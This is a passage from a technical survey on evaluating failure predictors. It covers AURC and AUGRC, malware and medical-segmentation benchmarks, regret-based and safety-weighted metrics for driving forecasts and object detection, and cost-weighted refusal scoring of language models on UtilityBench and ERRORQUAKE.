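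The carmaker's two failure predictors are applied to the same base model, so acc is the same for both. By the formula, AUGRC with 0/1 loss therefore ranks them exactly as AUROC does, and a 2.1-metre miss still counts the same as a 15-metre miss. Only a graded loss accounts for the size of the error, and AUGRC works with one as readily as AURC does. For the three orders of four forecasts above, AUGRC in metres is 0.44, 1.44 and 0.50, which gives the same ranking as AURC in metres.

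### A defence from malware detection

In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) chose E-AURC over AUGRC because E-AURC gives more weight to confident failures. They studied classifiers that label Android apps as harmful or harmless. Malware changes over time, and a confident mistake about a new app escapes review even if analysts examine every app the classifier is unsure about. Two sets of scores can have the same AUROC and still differ in how many of their errors are confident.

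Their data suggest that such failures are more than noise. One method, CADE, treats apps that look unlike the training data as the most likely errors. On recent apps, however, the errors were concentrated among those that looked typical, where CADE was most confident. A measure that gives these errors little weight could make a dangerous pattern look minor. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, many confident failures were labeling errors.

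Herzog and colleagues tested sixteen confidence scores on 30 months of apps, with a standard budget of 400 labels a month. At each budget they tried, the classifier that detected malware best, measured by a combination of precision and recall, did not have the lowest E-AURC. They acknowledge that E-AURC still depends on the classifier's error rate, so they report it alongside detection performance. The rankings by E-AURC and AUGRC had a correlation of 0.91, so the choice between them made little difference here.

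Their main argument for E-AURC is that it emphasises low coverage, where a system uses only its surest answers. This fits their own simulation poorly, because analysts there could take only about 400 apps a month, or 11.7% of arrivals on average, so the system had to accept around 88%. At any fixed coverage, an accepted error does the same damage wherever it ranks among the accepted outputs. Giving extra weight to the most confident errors makes sense if the operator may later cut coverage sharply, or will act on a small group of trusted outputs without checking them. If the range of likely coverages is known, averaging over that range alone is better than using either full area, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this.

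### A comparison on medical scans

The largest test of these ideas with a graded loss comes from medical image segmentation, where a base model outlines an organ or a tumour in a scan. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) asked which failure predictors best identify the scans whose outlines a person should correct or discard. Their loss is one minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The Dice score is twice the volume the regions share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so it is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for no overlap.

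Zenk and colleagues chose AURC after comparing it with the usual alternatives. AUROC requires a failure label, but many data sets have no natural Dice score below which an outline counts as a failure, and any cut-off discards information. AUROC also doesn't measure the quality of the base model's outlines. Mean absolute error requires the failure predictor to estimate the Dice score itself, which would exclude methods that only rank scans.

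A small example illustrates their objection to rank correlation. Four scans have losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, and a perfect predictor ranks them in that order, from most to least confident. Swapping the first two scans or the last two lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. But swapping the first two, which puts a poor outline ahead of a good one, raises AURC from 0.335 to 0.435, while swapping the last two, which are almost equally bad, raises it only to 0.336.

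The benchmark has five public collections of 3D scans and a simplified set of 2D brain images for quick experiments. Most test sets mix scans like those used in training with scans that differ from them.

| Data set | Training cases | Test cases | What differs in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 235 | 100 | more low-grade tumours |
| Heart | 190 | 450 | new makes of scanner |
| Prostate | 26 | 92 | other institutions |
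| Covid-19 lesions | 160 | 109 | other institutions |
| Kidney tumour | 367 | 122 | nothing |
| Brain tumour, 2D | 939 | 1,565 | artificial image faults |

Some methods combine the base model's uncertainty at each pixel into a single score for the scan, most simply by averaging. Predictions are often slightly uncertain along the edges of an outline, so a large organ can appear uncertain overall just because it has a long edge. Zenk and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out the edges, using only the least confident patch of the scan, and training a model to predict the Dice score from summaries of the uncertainty map.

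Another method calculates the Dice score between each pair of outlines from five separately trained networks and uses the average as its confidence, without an uncertainty map. A version that takes less computation gets its outlines from one network with dropout. The remaining methods score the whole scan at once. *Quality regression* is an error predictor that uses a network to estimate the Dice score from the scan and the outline. The Mahalanobis method is an out-of-distribution detector that measures how far the network's internal features for a scan are from those for the training scans. The third method trains a network on correct outlines and flags unusual ones.

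Agreement between the five networks gave the best results overall, often with an AURC close to that of a perfect ranking. The dropout version was a close second. On the kidney and Covid-19 data, agreement between the five networks had an AURC more than 0.1 lower than the averaged uncertainty of a single network, a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. The averaged uncertainty clearly beat random scores only on the heart and prostate data.

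Part of that gap arises because five networks together also segment better than one. AURC combines segmentation quality with ranking quality, so Zenk and colleagues compared rank correlations for the averaged uncertainty to check the ranking alone. The five networks ranked the scans better than the single network on every data set except the kidney tumours.

Quality regression often came third but did badly on the prostate and Covid-19 data. The methods that trained a model on uncertainty maps also helped on most data sets but failed badly on the prostate scans, probably because the 26 training scans contained too few examples of errors to learn from.

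Zenk and colleagues also scored the same methods on recognising unfamiliar scans. The Mahalanobis method came first on most data sets, though it was not among the best failure predictors. Many unfamiliar scans had good outlines, and some familiar ones had bad outlines, especially in the kidney and Covid-19 data.

Agreement between networks can also miss mistakes that all the networks share. On one kidney scan, all five networks marked tissue outside the kidneys as part of a kidney, so their agreement was high and the failure went undetected. On a Covid-19 scan, the average agreement was far from the true Dice score. This gap would increase the method's mean absolute error, but it does not worsen AURC as long as worse outlines still get lower agreement.

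A method based on Dice scores might have an unfair advantage when the loss is also based on them, so Zenk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss based on the distance between the predicted and true surfaces. The overall ranking hardly changed, and agreement between networks still ranked first. The largest change was on the Covid-19 data, where the Mahalanobis method now ranked first in some comparisons, although the scans, outlines and confidence scores were the same.

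## Large harmless errors and small dangerous ones

Measuring error in metres helps with safety only if larger errors tend to do more harm, and in traffic they often don't. Suppose the carmaker's base model makes three wrong forecasts.

| What happened | Error size | Harm, on the carmaker's own scale |
|---|---|---|
| A distant car turned left instead of right | 12 m | 0 |
| A parked car stayed put instead of pulling out | 6 m | 1 (needless braking) |
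| A car in the next lane drifted over the line | 0.8 m | 50 (collision) |

If a failure predictor can raise only one alarm, flagging the first forecast leaves the least error, 6.8 metres, but all of the harm remains. Flagging the third leaves 18 metres of error and almost no harm. With a failure threshold of 2 metres, the third forecast even counts as a success.

### Failures of a component and failures of the system

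Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, call a wrong forecast a *component-level* failure. A *system-level* failure is a forecast error that makes the whole robot or car perform worse. In one of their examples, a car wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, and the error has no consequences. In another, it predicts that a stranded truck will move, and the car crashes.

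Many failure predictors monitor only the component. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) proposes a detector that tracks forecast errors over time and raises an alarm when their distribution shifts. The errors in the paper's data fall into a group of small ones and a group of large ones, which the paper calls "high-risk". The high-risk group made up between 5.9% and 42.3% of errors, depending on the forecaster and the data set. But "high-risk" refers only to the size of the error, so the group also includes large errors about distant cars.

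*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that plans closer to a human driver's path do not always lead to better driving. The driving model's plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in completed drives. The paper's method for correcting plans moved them by only centimetres relative to the human path, but raised the driving scores of two models by 16.5 and 9.5 points. This evidence is indirect because the errors are in the car's own plans, not in its forecasts of other road users. The smaller distance in collisions may also arise because collisions are more common in crowded scenes, where all possible paths are close together.

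### Carrying forecast errors into planning cost

In 2022, Farid and colleagues built a detector that compares the cost to the vehicle of what happens with the costs of M futures drawn from the forecaster. In the main test, the cost combined seven terms, including time to collision, distance to other road users, comfort and the speed limit. The detector raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as M − n of the predicted costs, where n sets the detector's sensitivity.

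Suppose the forecaster predicts that a car will stay in its lane. If the car turns into the vehicle's lane, the cost rises and the detector raises an alarm. If it turns the other way, the forecast may be just as wrong, but the cost falls and the detector raises no alarm. If the forecaster correctly predicted the dangerous turn, the predicted costs were already high, so the detector again raises no alarm and the planner has to handle the danger.

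Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share p of the predicted cost distribution. The detector has only M samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top share begins. They prove two limits on how often this happens:

probability of a false alarm ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(M, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

probability of a miss ≤ Σᵢ₌ₙ₊₁ᴹ C(M, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ⁱ

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of M. A false alarm can only happen if n or fewer of the samples fall in the top share, and a miss only if more than n do. Exactly one of these conditions must hold, so the two limits add up to 1. The table shows the limits for 59 samples and a top share of 5%.

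| Alarm when the observed cost is at least as high as | Limit on false alarms | Limit on misses |
|---|---|---|
| all 59 predicted costs (n = 0) | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| 53 of the 59 (n = 6) | 97.3% | 2.7% |

An engineer can therefore get a useful guarantee on one kind of mistake but not on both. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis rather than to the detector, which kept both rates low in practice. The guarantees also cover only mistakes caused by having a limited number of samples. A cost in the top 5% of the predictions may still be harmless, and one outside the top 5% may be harmful.

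The main test had 2,568 stretches of simulated driving. A person compared plots of the forecasts and true paths and labelled 3.5% of the stretches as containing a harmful forecast error. The detector had an AUROC of 0.946. A component-level detector, which flagged movements that the forecaster had given a low probability, reached only 0.693. But an existing statistical test applied to the same planning costs reached 0.932, so most of the gain seems to come from using costs at all. At its best setting, the detector missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other stretches. Because harmful errors were rare, these rates imply a precision of only about 28%.

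The version set to keep misses below 5% missed 13.9%. Farid and colleagues explain that the top 5% of costs didn't match what the person considered harmful. The best setting was roughly the top 35%. They also ran the detectors on collision-free recordings of human drivers. The component-level detector flagged 58.5% of the stretches, and the version set to limit misses flagged 6.4%.

### Regret

A high cost doesn't show that a better forecast would have helped. If another driver swerves into the vehicle with no time to react, the cost is high whatever the vehicle does. *Regret* separates the two cases by comparing the action taken with the best one in hindsight. Let R(a) be the reward of action a, a number for how well it turns out given what the other road users really did. Then:

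regret = R(best action in hindsight) − R(action taken)

Regret is zero for a harmless forecast error if the vehicle would have done the same thing with a correct forecast, and it is also zero for an unavoidable crash. *WhatIf* (2026), on robots that handle objects, uses regret this way to separate failures caused by the choice of action from failures that no action could have avoided. Regret is a graded loss, so an evaluator can use it in place of error in metres in selective risk, AURC or AUGRC.

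Nakamura and colleagues see two problems with using rewards. Some planners have no reward function, because they learn from examples which movements are likely and choose among those. The same difference in reward may also mean different things in different scenes. In one of their simulated scenes, a car wrongly expects a stopped truck to accelerate, starts to change lanes and collides. In another, a car swerves aggressively at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic. The collision has a regret of 11.4 and the swerve 11.7, so the collision scores slightly better.

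Their solution is to turn rewards into probabilities. For a planner with a reward function, each candidate action gets a probability that grows exponentially with its reward:

P(a) = exp(R(a)) / Σ exp(R(b)), with the sum over all candidate actions b

probability regret = P(best action in hindsight) − P(action taken)

The result lies between 0 and 1. The truck scene now scores 0.56 and the intersection 0.34, which fits the intuition that the collision was worse.

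The formula gives a less reassuring explanation for these numbers. It can be rewritten as:

probability regret = P(best action in hindsight) × (1 − exp(−reward regret))

With a reward regret of 11.4, the last factor is 0.99999, so if each published figure describes a single decision, 0.56 and 0.34 are just the probabilities of the best action in each scene. The table shows the consequences in three invented scenes with three possible actions each.

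| Rewards of the two other actions | Reward of the action taken | Reward regret | Probability regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | −2 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 10 | −2 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 2 | −90 | 100 | 1.00 |

The second scene scores half as much as the first because there were two good actions to choose from, although the action taken was equally bad. The third scores the same as the first, although the outcome was far worse. Probability regret is useful for finding scenes where one action was clearly right and the car took a different one. But above a reward regret of about 5, it barely increases as the outcome gets worse, so, like a failure label, it doesn't show how large the largest failures are.

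### What regret found in simulated driving

Nakamura and colleagues tested the measure on 96 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. They ranked the scenes by the forecaster's average displacement error (the mean distance between forecast and true positions) and by each version of regret, then took the 20 worst from each list. Only 7 of the 20 scenes with the worst displacement error were also among the worst by regret, while two random selections would share about 4. In one scene that was among the worst only by displacement error, most of the error came from a faraway vehicle that the forecaster repeatedly predicted would change lanes.

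The two versions of regret had 95% of their picks in common, or 19 scenes out of 20, so the calibration problem in the example made little difference to which scenes were selected.

The 2022 detector flagged all 96 scenes. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the real ones in the forecaster's training data that the predicted costs were far off everywhere. The detector also checks every road user at every moment and needs only one anomaly to flag a scene, so a long scene gives it many chances to raise an alarm. Regret avoids the first problem because it uses what the other drivers actually did. Because this information comes too late for a warning, regret can score a failure predictor but can't replace one.

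They also tried probability regret on a small wheeled robot whose planner had no reward function. The regret was 0.307 when a wrong forecast brought the robot unexpectedly close to a person, 0.053 when a wrong forecast made no difference, and 0.078 when the forecast was right. Each value comes from a single example, and the harmless error scored lower than the correct forecast, so small differences probably mean little.

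In the most practical test, Nakamura and colleagues checked whether high-regret scenes make better training data. They set aside 20 of the 96 scenes for testing and used some or all of the other 76 to train the forecaster further. Only three of the test scenes were high-regret, and the table shows the results on those three.

| Scenes used for further training | Average displacement error | Collision cost | Mean probability regret |
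|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.639 | 10.83 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.49 | 0.019 |
| 20 at random | 0.366 | 7.21 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.76 | 0.016 |
| all 76 | 0.326 | 1.18 | 0.013 |

The drop from 10.83 to 3.76 overstates the benefit of choosing scenes by regret. The three scenes counted as high-regret because the original forecaster had failed in them, so almost any change to it was likely to help. Even training on the lowest-regret scenes brought the cost down to 7.49. Training on random scenes is a fairer comparison, and the high-regret scenes still cut the cost by nearly half relative to that. Training on all 76 scenes did much better still, so selection by regret is mainly useful when training on everything would take too many resources.

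Displacement error hardly reflects these differences. It fell by only 2% between the last two rows, while collision cost fell by 69%. But mean probability regret also did not distinguish random scenes from high-regret ones, even though their collision costs differed widely. This may be because probability regret levels off for bad outcomes.

Each row is an average of three training runs, which show how much chance in training affects the results but not whether they would hold in other scenes. When Nakamura and colleagues kept a training term that discourages the forecaster from predicting collisions, the cost rose to 14.5, because many of the high-regret scenes contained collisions. When they picked training scenes by their worst moment instead of their average regret, in another single run, total collision cost was slightly higher (4.71 instead of 4.29), but the cost per frame of collision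 was lower (0.52 instead of 0.69).

### Missed and imaginary objects

The same question comes up one step earlier, when the vehicle detects the objects around it. Evaluators usually score object detectors by *average precision*, which combines precision and recall over all confidence levels. This measure gives every object the same weight, so a parked car 45 metres behind the vehicle counts as much as a moving car about to hit it.

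Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by how much it matters for the vehicle. They use its distance d, the closest distance r it would reach if both kept their current velocity, and the time t until then. Each value becomes a score between 0 and 1. For distance, the score is:

κ_d = max(0, 1 − d² / D²)

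D is a cut-off beyond which distance no longer matters, and κ_r and κ_t work in the same way with cut-offs of their own. The object's weight combines the three:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

*Safety-weighted recall* is the total weight of the objects the detector finds, divided by the total weight of all the objects. With cut-offs of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 10 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 4 seconds has a weight of almost exactly 1. A car 28 metres away and moving off has a weight of 0.13. A detector that finds only one of these cars has an ordinary recall of 50%, whichever one it finds. Its safety-weighted recall is 89% if it finds the near car and 11% if it finds the distant one.

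Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine object detectors using 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, the ranking differed from the average-precision ranking in 567 combinations. With a limit of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. The choice of weights therefore matters, but these differences don't show which ranking is safer.

The main alternative is *planning KL-divergence*, or PKL, which Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed in 2020. An evaluator runs a planner once with the detected objects and once with the true ones, then measures how much the two probability distributions over the vehicle's future positions differ. A PKL of zero means the detector's mistakes had no effect on the plan.

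*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares the two approaches. The table shows its results for two detectors, PointPillars and SSN, in a scene where the vehicle turns right at an intersection. The weighted score combines safety-weighted recall with similarly weighted precision. Higher weighted scores and lower PKL values are better.

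| Detections | Weighted score, PointPillars | Weighted score, SSN | PKL, PointPillars | PKL, SSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.693 | 0.955 | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| One imaginary car added | 0.633 | 0.845 | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest real car removed | 0.556 | 0.799 | 4.50 | 3.31 |

In the first row, the two measures rank the detectors in opposite orders. PointPillars reported two imaginary cars almost directly in front of the vehicle, which lowered its weighted score but barely affected the plan. A third imaginary car changed the plan drastically. For SSN, removing the nearest real car from its detections improved PKL from 3.67 to 3.31 because the plan happened to move closer to the correct one, even though missing that car would not make a detector safer.

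Over 894 scenes, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.32. In the other versions of the test it ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, and it was highest when Rønnestad and colleagues deleted some detections from scenes with at most four cars. They recommend using both measures. The weighted scores separate missed objects from imaginary ones, which PKL can't do. PKL can pick up the combined effects of several mistakes, but it measures how much a plan changes, not whether the new plan is worse. They didn't check either measure against collisions.

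Newer measures are more closely tied to physical consequences. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe detection mistakes from those that could cause a collision, and leaves out objects hidden from view. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up the braking that would be triggered by detecting objects that aren't there, and takes the hardest braking that missed objects would require. This gives the two kinds of mistake separate scores in units an engineer can interpret. The paper lists as future work tests against closed-loop driving, in which the car acts on its own outputs and the scene changes in response.

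### Dependence on a planner, a reward and a simulator

A planner-based score applies only to the planner used to compute it. A forecast error that is harmless with a cautious planner, which keeps large gaps, may cause a crash with a bolder one. This is partly an advantage for the carmaker, which wants to know how its own car will behave and can repeat the evaluation after each update. But someone choosing a forecaster or detector for many different cars needs a measure that holds across planners. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes one for object detection that uses only the geometry of the boxes around objects, and checks it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. For forecasts, *Closing the Loop* (2025) pairs several forecasters with different planners in simulation, which could show whether a ranking of forecasters stays the same when the planner changes.

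Regret also depends on how well the planner uses its forecasts. Nakamura and colleagues assume that it chooses well given those forecasts, but a faulty planner can produce high regret even when every forecast is right. To tell whether the forecaster is at fault, an evaluator would have to rerun the planner with the true movements and see whether it does better.

To write a reward function, someone must decide how much lost time or discomfort is as bad as a given risk of collision. Probability regret still depends on this choice when the planner has a reward function, because the probabilities come from the same rewards. If the planner learned from examples instead, the training data define good driving, so any bad habits in the data count as good driving too. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner can also give poor regret estimates in situations far from its training data.

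The calculation of regret also keeps the other road users' recorded movements fixed while it varies the car's action, but a driver behind might have braked if the car had braked. The best action in hindsight may therefore work only if nobody reacts. *WhatIf* addresses a similar problem for robots by simulating alternative actions under the physical conditions it infers from the failed attempt, but people's reactions are harder to infer than an object's weight or friction.

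In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the forecaster's average displacement error was 0.37 on recorded traffic and over 0.6 in the simulated scenes. Some of the high-regret scenes may therefore reflect simulated drivers behaving in ways real drivers wouldn't.

Recent work on planners that use *world models*, networks that predict the results of an action, also supports using regret as a measure. *AD-WM* (2026) compares five such models, each trained three times. The model with the lowest prediction error had the lowest success rate, and the one with the highest error succeeded most often, in 52.0% of tasks. This reversal is weak evidence on its own, because each model represents the world with its own internal numbers, so the errors aren't on a common scale. But over the 15 training runs, the correlation between success and low regret in choosing among candidate actions was 0.86.

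*Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) proves that prediction error can shrink to zero while regret stays above a fixed positive value. In its construction, the goal is out of reach, so the planner has to choose which kind of remaining error to accept. The model's internal representation weights some directions more heavily than the real task does, so the planner picks the wrong compromise even though its predictions are exact. The theorem covers one constructed family of cases and doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

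Plain distance may still be good enough in simple traffic. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) says that error-based measures are often sufficient on highways and other roads with little interaction, so it includes displacement error in its evaluation. The carmaker could then make the extra assumptions about planners and rewards only for crowded junctions.

None of these measures is easy to apply once a failure predictor is running in a real car. If an alarm makes the car brake and no collision follows, the outcome looks the same as after a false alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, notes that preventing a failure doesn't make the alarm false, and that counting false alarms requires independent labels. The carmaker could get such labels by replaying the recorded scene in simulation without the alarm, or by having a person judge it, as Farid and colleagues did.

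## Putting a cost on answers that are right or wrong

A forecast can be off by 2 metres or 20 metres, but a language model's answer to a factual question is often simply right or wrong. A wrong answer about what year a bridge opened counts as one error, and so does a wrong answer about how much painkiller to give a child, although the second could do more harm. An evaluator can account for harm by giving each question a *consequence cost*, a number for the harm that a wrong answer would do, or by grading how severe each wrong answer is.

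These two methods can give different results. If the right dose is 5 millilitres, the consequence cost is the same for answers of 6 and 50 millilitres, because it depends only on the question. A severity grade can differ between the two answers, but only after someone has checked them. A failure predictor can use the consequence cost before that check.

A language model that can refuse to answer acts as its own failure detector. A refusal is an alarm, a wrong answer is a miss, and refusing a question the model would have answered correctly is a false alarm. But some questions have no correct answer, and a refusal is the right output for those.

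### How UtilityBench sets its costs

UtilityBench, the benchmark that Lei and colleagues built, has 15,000 questions. Half are answerable and come from 17 public data sets on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The other half call for a refusal because they leave out necessary information or contain a false premise. Each response earns or loses points, called utility:

| Outcome | Utility |
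|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 |
| Refusal of a question that calls for one | +1 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to a question that calls for refusal | −L |
| Refusal of an answerable question | −C |

L is the question's consequence cost. C, which is the same for every question, stands for the trouble of getting the answer elsewhere. Lei and colleagues set C to 2 in their main tests.

To find L, they used *best-worst scaling*, in which judges compare items instead of giving absolute numbers. Each judge saw four questions and picked the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The judges were language models instructed to imagine an ordinary adult relying on the wrong answer. Two models judged each of 18,750 groups of four, and more models judged the groups on which those two disagreed. Each question appeared in five groups on average.

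A statistical model, called Bradley-Terry, then gives each question i a score ηᵢ so that the scores fit the judges' choices as well as possible:

probability that judges consider i worse than j = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(ηᵢ) + exp(ηⱼ))

Lᵢ = 2 × exp(ηᵢ − median η)

The median cost is therefore 2, the mean is 5.12, and the costs range from 0.07 to 104.7. Lei and colleagues chose a median of 2 because research on monetary choices suggests that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as equal gains.

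The ratio between two of these costs reflects how often judges would consider one question worse than the other, not how much more harm it does. If one question has a cost of 10 and another a cost of 1, the formula implies that judges would consider the first worse in 10 of 11 comparisons, but the harm need not be ten times as large. If every judge agreed that losing 5,000 dollars is worse than losing 4,000, the fitted ratio could be enormous, although the first loss is only a quarter larger.

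### When to answer and when to refuse

With costs in place, we can work out how sure a model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that its answer to an answerable question is correct. Answering has an expected utility of p − (1 − p)L, and refusing has a utility of −C. Answering is at least as good when:

p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C

p(1 + L) ≥ L − C

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C at 2, the model should answer only if it is at least 73% sure when an error costs 10, and at least 97% sure when an error costs 100. Under this rule, the model should always answer if an error costs 2 or less, because a wrong answer is then no worse than a refusal. Half of the benchmark's questions have costs this low.

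This rule assumes that the question has an answer, which a model facing UtilityBench doesn't know. Let a be the probability that the question is answerable, and let p be the probability of a correct answer if it is. Refusing then has an expected utility of (1 − a) − aC, and the same steps give:

p ≥ 1/a − (1 + C) / (1 + L)

The table shows the required p when C is 2.

| Consequence cost L | Certainly answerable | 90% likely to be answerable | 50% likely to be answerable |
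|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always answer | always answer | always answer |
| 2 | always answer | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | never answer |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.84 | never answer |
| 100 | 0.97 | never answer | never answer |

A small doubt about whether a question has an answer is therefore enough to rule out answering when an error would be very costly.

An evaluator could also keep AURC and use the consequence cost as its loss. Lei and colleagues object that this ignores the value of correct answers. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1, and another has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. Their expected losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so AURC with these losses favours accepting the first. If a correct answer is worth 1, the expected utilities are 0.01 and 0.80, so the second is far more useful. Ranking by expected loss suits someone who only wants to limit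 harm, but a system that ranks this way may mostly give worthless answers.

Their own measure, *UtilityAUC*, counts both. It sorts a model's responses by confidence, keeps the most confident ones and replaces the rest with refusals. It then averages the utility over every possible number of kept responses and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible score and 1 the best.

In the main comparison, however, the confidence score had only two values, 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, so the results don't show whether a model was less confident in its most serious mistakes. In a smaller test with 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues asked five models to state their confidence as a percentage. Using those percentages raised UtilityAUC by about 0.06 for each model, or by 0.03 to 0.04 if the prompt also told the model to refuse when unsure.

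### Why the more accurate model scored lower

Lei and colleagues tested 20 language models with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and prompted each one to refuse when unsure. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: correct | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 22.4% | 15.6% |
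| Answerable questions: refused | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Questions that call for refusal: refused | 62.4% | 91.9% |
| Questions that call for refusal: answered | 37.6% | 8.1% |
| UtilityAUC | 0.730 | 0.823 |

One question, with a consequence cost of 14.56, asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman whose hands tremble, but gives no diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended a drug. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer, and the benchmark counts the refusal as correct. But Gemini 3.6 Flash also refused to explain when evidence counts as hearsay, which has a standard legal definition that GPT-5.6 Sol gave correctly.

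Lei and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to costs. GPT-5.6 Sol does better on subjects where errors have a low cost and loses more on subjects where they have a high cost. We can check how much of the reversal depends on unequal costs by giving every error the same cost and recalculating the average utility per question from the percentages above.

| Cost of every error | Answerable, GPT-5.6 Sol | Answerable, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Calls for refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol | Calls for refusal, Gemini 3.6 Flash |
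|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.76 |
| 5.12 (the mean) | −0.45 | −0.63 | −1.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.39 | −3.13 | 0.11 |

Across both kinds of question, Gemini 3.6 Flash is ahead whenever an error costs more than about 0.66. On answerable questions alone, it is ahead only if an error costs more than about 7.9. So the reversal comes mainly from the questions that call for refusal, which make up half of the benchmark, and it doesn't require unequal costs. A hospital whose staff rarely ask unanswerable questions might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

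Another pair of models gives better evidence that unequal costs matter. GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 67.6% and 66.0% of the answerable questions correctly, refused 74.1% and 76.4% of those that called for refusal, and answered 60.7% and 60.1% of all questions. If all errors had the same cost, their UtilityAUC scores would be within 0.01 of each other, whatever that cost was, but the actual scores were 0.717 and 0.668. The gap must come from which questions they got wrong, with Claude Haiku 4.5 making its errors on questions where errors had higher costs.

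Step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but less likely to refuse. With reasoning on, MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60.5% to 73.7%, but its refusal rate on questions that called for refusal fell from 82.1% to 57.6%. Its UtilityAUC fell from 0.748 to 0.691. For three other models, UtilityAUC rose slightly or barely changed.

Asking models to weigh the consequences themselves didn't reliably help either. Lei and colleagues told four models to consider how harmful a wrong answer would be before responding, and only one scored higher than with the simpler instruction to refuse when unsure. The penalty for a wrong answer may therefore need to be set outside the model, at least when the model sees one question at a time.

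### Equal error rates and different severity

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades the wrong answers instead of the questions. In the test, 21 open-weight language models answer 10,000 factual questions, and other language models grade each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in half-point steps.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a detail is wrong but the answer is essentially correct | a wrong middle name |
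| 2 | a claim that a reader would rely on is wrong | the wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | the whole answer rests on a wrong claim | the wrong law in reply to a legal question |
| 4 | much of the answer is invented, with no sign of doubt | a court case that never happened |

This scale measures how wrong an answer is, which may differ from how much harm it does. An answer that names a nonexistent novel would get a 4, while one that gives a wrong drug dose might get only a 2 or 3.

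Wang summarises each model's errors by a slope, b, which comes from the study of earthquakes. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors at or above that grade falls by a factor of 10ᵇ. If b is 1, errors of grade 3 or more are a tenth as common as errors of grade 2 or more, and if b is 0.5, they are about a third as common. A low b is meant to show that a large share of the errors are severe.

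The paper's main claim is that b can distinguish models that the error rate can't. Wang reports that, with human grading, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models have error rates within five percentage points of each other but 95% confidence intervals for b that don't overlap. With grades from the language models, 31 pairs do.

The main example is a poor one. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong. Their slopes were 0.655 and 1.122, so DeepSeek-V3.2 should make more severe errors. But the paper also reports how often each model's errors reached a given grade, based on 4,000 questions.

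| Errors per million questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| Grade 2 or more | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| Grade 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Grade 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Grade 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

Ministral-14B made more errors than DeepSeek-V3.2 at every one of these levels except grade 3 or more, where the two models tied. The slopes are misleading because Wang's method chooses a different starting grade for each model. In the full test, DeepSeek-V3.2's slope covers all of its errors, while Ministral-14B's covers only those of grade 2.5 or more. When Wang fitted Ministral-14B's slope to all of its errors, the slope fell to 0.534, below DeepSeek-V3.2's.

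Simple counts support the general claim better. Llama-3.1-8B got 60.7% of the questions wrong and Qwen3-Next-80B got 59.2% wrong, but Llama's errors reached grade 3 about 39 times in 4,000 questions, compared with about 13 times for Qwen. Wang found significant differences in the rate of such errors in 58 pairs of models with similar overall error rates.

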